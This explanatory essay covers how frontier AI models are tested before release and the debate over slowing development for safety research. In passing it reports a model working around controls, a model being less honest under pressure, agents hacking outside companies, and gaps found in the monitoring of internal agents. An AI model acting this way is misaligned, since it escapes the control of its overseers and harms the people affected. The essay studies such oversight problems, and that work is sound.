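# Rapid AI development and the role of public research in assessing risks before deployment

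## What is studied before an AI model is released, and by whom?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Before selling access to a new model, a company tests it for dangers, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon or would ignore its users' instructions. Some outside organisations test it too. New models now follow each other quickly. For example, one nonprofit evaluator published pre-release findings on four of Anthropic's models between June and November 2026.

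Many researchers argue that independent safety research cannot keep up with the pace of AI development, and that developers should hold back each stronger system until the research catches up. Critics answer that waiting also has drawbacks, or that researchers cannot finish the work without putting the systems to use. Knowing what happens to a model before its public release helps in judging between these views.

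Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. Internal use means the developer's own use of the model in its research and operations, which can start well before release. Deployment covers both, so "before deployment" can mean a much earlier date than "before release."

### One model's path to release

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, is a convenient case because the company described its path at length. The main source is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of more than 200 pages. (A system card is the account of tests and safeguards that a developer publishes alongside a new model.)

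Anthropic first trained the model on internet text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. The training data run to June 2026, at most about three months before the release. A second phase of training turned the raw model into an assistant meant to follow the company's written statement of values. During training, staff saved copies of the model at different points, called "snapshots", and kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

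During training, hardly anyone but the developer's staff can examine the model. Anthropic's staff, for example, searched training records for lying and for tricks that earn a high score without doing the task. Companies have historically brought in outsiders to test finished models shortly before release, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by TechCrunch. In the same article, Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, said that companies should be able to answer very basic questions about training, such as whether a model ever actively tried to undermine the training meant to align it. At present the public has to rely on the company's own answers.

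Anthropic's researchers and engineers next used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before its release. The company treats that experience as its most important evidence that the model could not replace its research staff. It also monitored the model at work and found it working around controls, apparently to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. For much of the argument about waiting, this internal use already counted as deployment, and it took place before the pre-release tests were published. The model's successor was also used internally, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits it with helping the company's engineers complete large software migrations during prerelease testing.

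Outsiders have seen little of this stage, though that has begun to change. In October 2026 Anthropic started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Formal testing overlaps with internal use. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement on the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill in virology or hacking, and for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving users or exceeding permissions without being asked to. They also look for weaknesses in safeguards, the filters and refusals that a determined user might get past. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Mythos 5.1, for example, had the strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic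 had released, but its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was slightly higher than one recent Anthropic model's and lower than two others'.

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. METR, an outside organization, checked only whether the model could automate AI research. METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. It ran its own three sets of tasks but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. OpenAI also uses outside assessors and divides their work into independent evaluations, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject experts.

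The developer then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Anthropic released the model in two forms with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted individuals and organisations. Anthropic never put an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general release. It judged the jump in capabilities large enough to restrict access to a limited set of partners working on cyber defence.

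After release, anyone can study the model, but with limits. A university group without special approval gets Fable, whose safeguards conceal some of the abilities the group may want to measure. Some models never reach outsiders. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses two that the company has no plans to release publicly.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and elicitation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards restrain it. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory virology, many of them based on images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

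In red-teaming, testers play the attacker. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic recruited specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence, who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They then rated its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. The chemists disagreed sharply, with two judging the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it 0. Red-teaming can find problems that a fixed list of questions would miss, but its results depend a good deal on who the testers are. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the practice as usually ad hoc.

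Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, so that a weak result is not mistaken for a weak model. In biology tests, for example, a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets the same mark as one that does not know the answer. Anthropic found that refusals were lowering several of its biology scores, so it took those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which still refused occasionally. The company thinks these refusals had little effect on its conclusions, which is plausible, but using the snapshot meant that experts tested a slightly different version from the one customers received.

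### Testing a model and developing the science

People who say that safety research needs more time can mean two rather different things, and a lot of the debate runs them together.

One kind of study is testing a finished model. Somebody runs existing tests on the model and writes up the results, which takes days or weeks.

The other is developing the science that determines which tests to run and what their results mean. This work takes years, and its start isn't tied to the completion of any particular model.

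In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but did not get one (METR, 2026). METR wrote that to find a bound by testing alone, it would first have to develop more hard tasks, so another two weeks with the same 38 would presumably have helped little. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* describes a similar limit that METR met in March with Mythos Preview. METR was estimating that model's "50 percent time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human would need. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

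Harder tests are needed, and so is research into what a score implies about the real world. Anthropic plans to retire a biology evaluation that tests whether models can design DNA that evades screening by the companies that synthesise it. The company now doubts that a good score is strong evidence that the designs would work biologically. It has also stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research skill, because recent models had exceeded the best human results and the tests were no longer very informative.

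The virology benchmark has a similar but smaller problem. After Anthropic updated the software that runs it, two older models swapped places. Claude Opus 5 had led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56, but after the update it trailed by 0.55 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider differences of this size meaningful, and it is probably right, but somebody still has to establish how large a meaningful difference would be.

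Anthropic's safety policy sets ability thresholds that call for stronger precautions, but it is often unclear what result would show that a model had reached one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company that its newest model fell short of the higher biology threshold, but complained that nobody had said what number would have crossed it. Even people with access to the same private material can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

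*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) treats the science of AI evaluation as not yet mature, and finds that red-teaming and one-off audits fall well short of systematic assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has written that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, though they can offer a snapshot of its abilities and weaknesses. Evaluators have made plenty of progress, but the systems they test keep improving. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), from a textbook on AI safety, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In late 2024, its creators expected the problems to remain beyond AI's abilities for several years. Within a few months, an OpenAI model had solved a quarter of them.

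"More time" means different things for testing and for the science behind it. For testing, it means holding back a particular model for some extra days or weeks while evaluators finish. A few weeks per model would do little for the science, which would benefit more from years of work done in advance or a slower rise in capabilities, so that methods have a chance to catch up with the models they are supposed to measure. The two activities support each other, since researchers learn which tests fail by trying them on the latest models. But it is consistent to think that four weeks is ample for testing and that the science is ten years behind.

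### Who does public research

Public research is done by people who do not answer to the developer, and its methods and results are open to scrutiny. Universities, government institutes and nonprofits do most of it, and they tend to do different parts of it.

University groups tend to focus on the science. For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led survey with contributors from MIT, Stanford and a range of nonprofits, catalogues the unsolved problems at each stage of managing risk, from planning to mitigation. It sorts them by whether experts lack a consensus, AI practice clashes with established risk management, or everyone agrees on what to do and companies have not done it. This distinction is useful because only some of the problems need more research. Researchers can do this kind of work without a company's permission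 or access to an unreleased model.

AISI, a government institute, tests models before release, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the institute's results. Its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An early CAISI staff member told Lawfare that its original mandate was to advance the science of AI safety through guidelines, research and pre-deployment testing.

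METR is the most prominent nonprofit that tests AI models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. TIME reported that she worried plans to test AI for danger might be relying on tests that did not yet exist.

Companies also publish a great deal of safety research worth taking seriously. The system card for Mythos 5.1 includes unflattering findings, such as that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Company researchers can also see things that nobody else can. But the developer controls this research. It picks the questions, decides what to publish, and has a product whose release depends on the results. Outsiders usually cannot rerun the tests on the same version of the model. Anthropic says it cannot share everything because some of the information is commercially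 sensitive or could help malicious actors.

Outsiders can check only part of some independent research, so the line between company and public research is less clear than the definition suggests. METR does not answer to Anthropic, and Anthropic did not pay it for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation. However, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, and METR used one source of information that it could not disclose. METR's staff saw far more of Anthropic's internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

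### What people disagree about

Most people in the debate would accept the outline above, but they disagree about what should follow from it, mainly over three questions.

- Does safety research need more time than it gets, or would more staff, money and access do the same job at the present pace?
- How much research is enough to justify putting a model to use, given that the tests themselves are still under development?
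- Can researchers do that work before deployment, or does some of the evidence appear only once a model is doing real work for real people?

A person's view of pre-deployment research doesn't determine whether they support delaying a release. Someone might think the research is badly short of time and still oppose a delay because they believe the missing evidence will come only from use. Someone else might think that pre-deployment research could settle a great deal, and that companies have already done enough of it for their current models.

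## Why might safety research need more time than it gets?

The case for giving safety research more time rests on four claims:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than researchers' ability to judge them.
2. Hiring more researchers would not be enough, because some of the work takes years however many people do it.
3. If developers slowed down, researchers would make good use of the extra time.
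4. Some of the failures that research might prevent would be permanent.

If all four are true, developers have a strong reason to slow down, or to hold back stronger systems, while the research catches up. The argument needs all of them. If researchers can already judge the systems well, they don't need more time, and if hiring would solve the problem, companies and governments could pay for more researchers. If nobody uses the extra time well, the delay has drawbacks and no benefit. And if developers could repair every failure, it might be better to release a system, see what goes wrong and fix it.

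People who accept the argument still disagree about how much to slow down. Some want a pause, meaning a complete stop for a while. Others want "pacing", which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without necessarily stopping.

### How the argument developed

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop people developing a technology with large commercial potential, but that they can influence how quickly different technologies arrive and in what order. He coined the phrase "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, that would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. At the time, Bostrom still thought it desirable to get superintelligence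 (AI far more capable than humans) early, since it could help with other risks and people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway.

The writer Scott Alexander recalls in *Against SURA* (2026) that until about 2023, people worried about AI mostly thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for a race. Katja Grace objected in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people met enormous difficulties in technical safety work with enthusiasm, but took the difficulties of slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject. She had no strong view on whether to slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

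The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 30,000 people eventually signed this open letter, which called for companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, while policymakers worked on new regulators, liability rules and public funding for technical safety research. The leading companies did not pause. When the six months ended, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023).

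In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, names three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Restraint matters because safety progress takes time, and without it researchers get only as much time as competition allows. Carlsmith is much more confident that the world should "build the brakes" than that it will succeed in doing so, particularly across borders.

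On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

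OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and by early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Mowshowitz quotes an early tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for a slowdown. He wants companies to take enough time to align their models (get them to pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that the companies have done so. Training and technical progress would continue.

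### Is the gap growing?

Models have already become too capable for some of the tests meant to measure them. The argument that safety research needs more time also requires that the gap between what models can do and what researchers can measure is growing, or at least not closing on its own.

Amodei expects it to grow because AI now does more and more of the work of building the next AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He writes that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Evaluators still have to invent new tests, and legislatures still have to pass laws. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He noted that in four years AI went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of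 the code at the major AI companies.

Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment, and feared that protective work would fall behind. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed as Xerxes said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters, which is probably the more worrying problem. People know how to write harder maths problems, though the work is laborious, but nobody has a reliable way to predict how a system will behave in situations that testers cannot reproduce. It is therefore hard even to say how much time that research would need.

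This testimony deserves some weight because employees see things that outsiders don't, but it comes only from people who were worried enough to sign. A gap in measurement also isn't always dangerous. If a model clearly falls short of some threshold, its developer can release it without knowing exactly how far short it falls. METR, for example, could still judge the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. Assessment does seem to be falling behind, but that is more reason to worry about the next few generations of models than about the ones already on sale.

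### Would more researchers solve the problem?

Companies could hire more safety researchers instead of slowing down. If the amount of research done were simply the number of researchers multiplied by each one's monthly output and the number of months, doubling the staff would achieve as much as doubling the time, and would be far more convenient for the companies.

Adding people speeds up some research tasks. Twenty people can write a hundred test questions much faster than one person can. But a lot of research has to happen in order, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. METR measures tasks by how long they take a human, so confirming that a task takes a skilled person a month requires someone to spend a month on it. Evaluators can estimate the figure instead, but that makes the measurement less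 reliable for the long tasks needed to test the best models. Likewise, a study of how relying on a chatbot for a year affects people takes a year.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, describes how much time extra workers can save. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n times as many workers need s + (1 − s)/n of the original time. For example, if a research programme would take ten years and 30% of it is sequential, ten times the staff would finish in 3.7 years, and unlimited staff would still need three. The 30% is only illustrative, since the real figure for safety research is unknown and presumably varies a lot between topics.

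Safety research may also have too few people. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, which is a large part of why he wants AI to do much of the work.

On the other hand, waiting would not fix the problems described in the Oxford-led survey that companies have not addressed even though everyone agrees on what to do. More people, money and access would probably help a lot with testing individual models. They would help less with the underlying science, where more of the work has to be done in sequence.

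### An illustrative model

A small model helps to show what people are disagreeing about. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose one scale could measure both how capable the best AI is and the highest level of capability that researchers can reliably judge. The gap is the difference between the two. When developers work at full speed, the best AI's capability grows by c points a year. If they slow to a fraction f of that speed, it grows by c × f points a year.

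The level that researchers can judge rises for two reasons. They make a points of progress a year without any new models, by studying existing ones and improving their methods. They also learn from having new models to study, which gives them b points for every point that capability rises. Altogether they gain a + b × c × f points a year, so each year the gap grows by

c × f × (1 − b) − a

With c = 10, a = 2 and b = 0.5, the results at different speeds are as follows.

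| Speed (f) | Growth in capability | Growth in what researchers can judge | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full speed) | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 (full stop) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The gap widens by 3 points a year at full speed but by only 0.5 at half speed. It narrows below 40% of full speed.

The result depends heavily on a and b. If a is zero, researchers learn only from new models, and slowing down makes the gap grow more slowly but never closes it. If b is above 1, researchers learn more than enough from each new model to make up for its extra capability, so the gap is already closing. Slowing down then makes things worse because the gap closes more slowly.

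Those are changes per year, but the width of the gap when AI reaches some dangerous level, whenever that happens, might matter more. With the numbers in the table, capability rises 10 points in one year at full speed, and researchers gain 7. At half speed, the same rise takes two years, and researchers gain 9. Measured this way, slowing down helps whenever a is above zero, even if b is above 1, because researchers face the same model with more years of other work behind them. If a is zero, they face it later but with the same gap.

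The model can also represent Bostrom's idea of speeding up protective work. The gap would hold steady if a rose from 2 to 5 at full speed, or if development slowed to 40% of full speed with a still at 2. Funding safety research can raise a, and pacing development can lower f. But if too much of the research has to be done in sequence, there is a limit to how much funding can raise a.

This account leaves out a lot. Researchers may understand a model's abilities well in chemistry and badly in hacking, and a single number can't represent that difference. Also, nobody simply chooses f. Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to chips, so capabilities could keep advancing during an official slowdown. He also worries about "overhangs", in which progress builds up during the slowdown and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it.

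### What would researchers do with the time?

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking. Slowing down to work on their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment.

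In the model's terms, Amodei thinks that a was close to zero in 2023 and is now large. That is plausible for research on deception and loss of control, since it is hard to study a behaviour that no system shows. Opponents of a pause similarly argued at the time that it would leave researchers testing their ideas on weak models.

This argument is less convincing as an answer to everything the 2023 signatories wanted. They listed uses for the time in some detail, and most of these, such as auditing, liability rules and public research funding, did not depend on having stronger models. More than three years later, Amodei (2026) himself proposed laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A head start on those would have been useful, though it is unclear whether six months would have produced much of one.

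Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that developers may have to pace AI for another reason, to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That presumably includes repairing vulnerable software before attackers can use AI to find the flaws. Such work is not safety research, and a slowdown long enough for hardening might be too short for safety research, or the reverse.

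Advocates of a full pause tend to think Amodei is asking for far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. The US lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he has in mind, so he thinks it would probably have to be international. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious. The starting gap seems to matter so much to this disagreement because a large gap takes years to close. In the model, if the gap is already 10 points and a is 2, a complete stop needs five years to close it, and stopping for one or two years would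 remove only 2 to 4 points.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares rapid AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the only safe option is to stop. He first understood Amodei's September proposal as slowing to about 50, but after reading the November essay he decided that 85 was more accurate. The comparison works if nobody can learn where the edge is while the car is moving. If researchers can learn about the risks as development continues, slowing down gives them more time to do so, and the question becomes how much to slow down.

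Amodei rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system, so no past project shows whether the work takes two years or twenty. Anyone confident of either figure is relying mostly on a theory of how hard alignment is.

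A slowdown helps safety research only if someone uses the extra time for it. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, so he doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to go public and boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. Even a well-meaning company faces a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer to slow down together, but each stands to lose customers if it slows down alone. Under that pressure, a company could easily use a slowdown to prepare its next product.

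Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that would address part of this problem. One company stops its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities research. It moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. The company can begin without an industry-wide agreement because it defines the pause in terms of its own teams. This is at least a plan for using the time, though outsiders would need some way to check how the company divided the staff between alignment and product work.

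Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which only halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. Governments would find a halt easier to design than an international regime that also runs safety research and approves new systems. Such a regime may need its members to share algorithms and other secrets, which they could be reluctant to do. A treaty could therefore stop development and still do little to get the research done.

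### Can AI speed up the research?

If AI can automate AI research, it can presumably automate safety research too, which might end the shortage of researchers. AI agents may already be speeding up this work. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think that slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. He now thinks an extra six months might decide how things turn out. This is one person's impression, but his reasoning suggests that faster research makes each extra month more valuable, rather than reducing the need for extra time.

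Carlsmith makes the related point that even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work, it still matters how long they have to do it. People improving capabilities can use the same assistance. In the model, if AI doubles both a and c, the gap widens by 6 points a year at full speed instead of 3. Even to hold that rate at 3, a would have to rise from 2 to 7 while c doubled.

There is some reason to expect capabilities research to benefit from AI automation before safety research does. Capabilities research often has a clear score, such as whether a program runs faster or a model answers more questions correctly, and AI can try thousands of variations and keep the best. Deciding whether a safety method would hold up in a new situation takes more judgement. Some safety work, such as finding ways around a model's safeguards, also has a clear score, so automation should help there fairly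 soon.

Alexander would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Failing that, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to stay ahead of their rivals and then "burn the lead" by stopping near the last moment and using their few months' advantage for alignment research. He hopes that AI that is almost superintelligent could help with this research.

Suppose, in this model, that a company can stop only once, for six months. If it stops today, with a at 2, it narrows the gap by 1 point. If it waits two years and AI assistance has raised a to 10 by then, the same stop narrows the gap by 5 points. Saving the stop for later therefore makes sense, provided nothing goes badly wrong in the meantime. But two years at full speed may widen the gap by as much as 6 points, and the company would then be relying on systems it understands less well than today's to do its most important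 safety work.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this plan is functionally the same as that of people who openly want to win the race. Both groups believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the right people to build it, and conclude that they should go faster. Buterin has a point about the incentives, since a company can always say that the right moment to stop has not arrived. Alexander does list making sure that companies actually use up their lead among the plan's requirements.

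It is an open question whether alignment could work at all under racing conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, takes seriously the view that it is close to hopeless, but allows that it may be difficult and quite achievable. That uncertainty seems reasonable. AI assistance is a good reason to expect *a* to rise, but a much weaker reason to expect it to rise soon enough.

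### Permanent failures

People usually make a new technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Bostrom argued that this doesn't work for existential risks, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. So people who wait for a visible demonstration of the danger may act too late.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold the strongest version of this view. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with something like current methods. They think such a system would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, criticised the July letter for treating the danger too gently. He wrote that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%, and that a bridge would be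 closed at once if engineers disagreed about it like that.

Many people who favour slowing down do not share MIRI's confidence, and the argument doesn't require it. Carlsmith's version assumes only that there may be realistic scenarios in which humanity must be able to restrain AI development to survive. Someone who accepts that such scenarios exist but opposes any preparation for restraint effectively has no plan for them.

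Most failures would be less permanent. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could probably recover from such a disaster and learn from it. For these failures, the case for waiting depends on whether the harm it would prevent outweighs the harm of delay. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights anyone can download. Because the case for waiting is stronger for some systems and forms of release than for others, a single rule for all of them would be hard to justify on these grounds.

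A pause might be hard to undo as well. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that recent progress depends on huge investment, which would be difficult to restart once investors lost confidence. On this view, a pause probably means an "AI winter", and never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent stop strange. She compares it to the fear of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

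Grace is probably right about the very long run, since funding has returned after each past AI winter. But a restart could take decades, and many people alive today would miss the benefits. So the objection has some force against an indefinite global pause, but very little against holding back a particular model for a few months, which would hardly drive investors away permanently.

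## Why should outsiders do the research, and what must they be able to see?

People who want outsiders, and not only developers, to do safety research argue that a company is badly placed to judge its own product, and that the public has little reason to take the company's word for the result. Leaving the research to developers would be simplest, because they have the models, the computing power and many of the most experienced researchers. Outsiders can't do much without access, and giving it to them creates risks.

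### What outsiders add

A company testing its own model has a financial interest in the result, and it can get the wrong answer even if everyone involved is honest. Engineers who have spent months building a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they designed it to stop, and may stop testing once it passes. OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation".

Outsiders also use different methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, separates assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods from those that only add to a developer's capacity. The first kind is a more demanding form of replication, because a conclusion that two teams reach using different methods is less likely to depend on a quirk of either team's test. Other researchers can only judge this if the teams explain what they did. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards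 for advanced AI* lists what a third-party evaluation should disclose, including the tools the model could use, the methods for bringing out its abilities, and the checks on the results.

Outsiders have found problems that the companies' own staff missed. OpenAI credits government testers in the US and UK with improvements to its systems. METR found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in March 2026, and worked with another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to find more at OpenAI in October. This doesn't show that outsiders are better at the work than insiders, because any fresh team with a few weeks to attack a system would probably find something.

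No company employs specialists in everything its models affect, from medicine to schools to elections. *Under the radar?* (2024), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe for people and society in real-world conditions. It also found that evaluators without existing ties to a company had limited access. Companies may therefore be missing much of the expertise that outsiders could offer.

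The last argument is about the public's right to know. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that people need to understand what companies are building so that they can prepare or object. In its example, people who don't know that a model can make photorealistic pictures of anything may be fooled because they have less reason to be suspicious of what they see. A company could publish this information itself, but readers would have to trust its account.

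### The case against outside access

Some of the information is dangerous. Criminals could follow a detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards, and they would like to have the version without safeguards that a tester may be given. They may also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. These risks are good reasons to vet evaluators and to publish some findings late or in outline, but weaker reasons to keep evaluators out, particularly as a company can have the most sensitive work done on its own premises and computers.

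Companies also worry about trade secrets. The fullest discussion is in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff at GovAI, an AI policy research institute. It accepts that evaluators working in a company's offices will overhear conversations and learn how its engineers approach problems, and that no contract can make them forget this. Other industries manage similar risks with rules. In American patent cases, the other side's experts read a company's source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to leave for a competitor.

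The objection about resources is harder to answer. When three outside researchers investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI model time in six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI provided it for free. A university department could hardly pay for one investigation of this size. METR is unusually well funded, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but even that would pay for fewer than 180, with nothing left for salaries.

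Qualified people are scarce too. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations may have to move staff from pre-release testing and research to work inside companies. More funding would help over a few years. Until then, outsiders who want to do expensive work will mostly depend on companies for computing power as well as access.

### What each kind of access can show

Outside researchers' access can range from a chat window to a company's internal systems. How much they need depends on what they want to find out.

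| What researchers can see | What they can find out |
|---|---|
| The finished model, through queries | What users can get the model to do, and whether its safeguards hold |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do if somebody got past the safeguards |
| The model's internal workings | Whether good behaviour in tests depends on the model recognising a test |
| Training records and earlier versions | Where a behaviour came from, and whether training removed it or only hid it |
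| Staff, documents and live systems | Whether the company would notice and stop a misbehaving model |

Most outside evaluation has so far relied on sending queries to the model. This is enough for much useful research, such as testing whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and other groups can repeat the work. But refusals can hide dangerous abilities, so developers sometimes provide a version with fewer safeguards or none. METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, both received such versions when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

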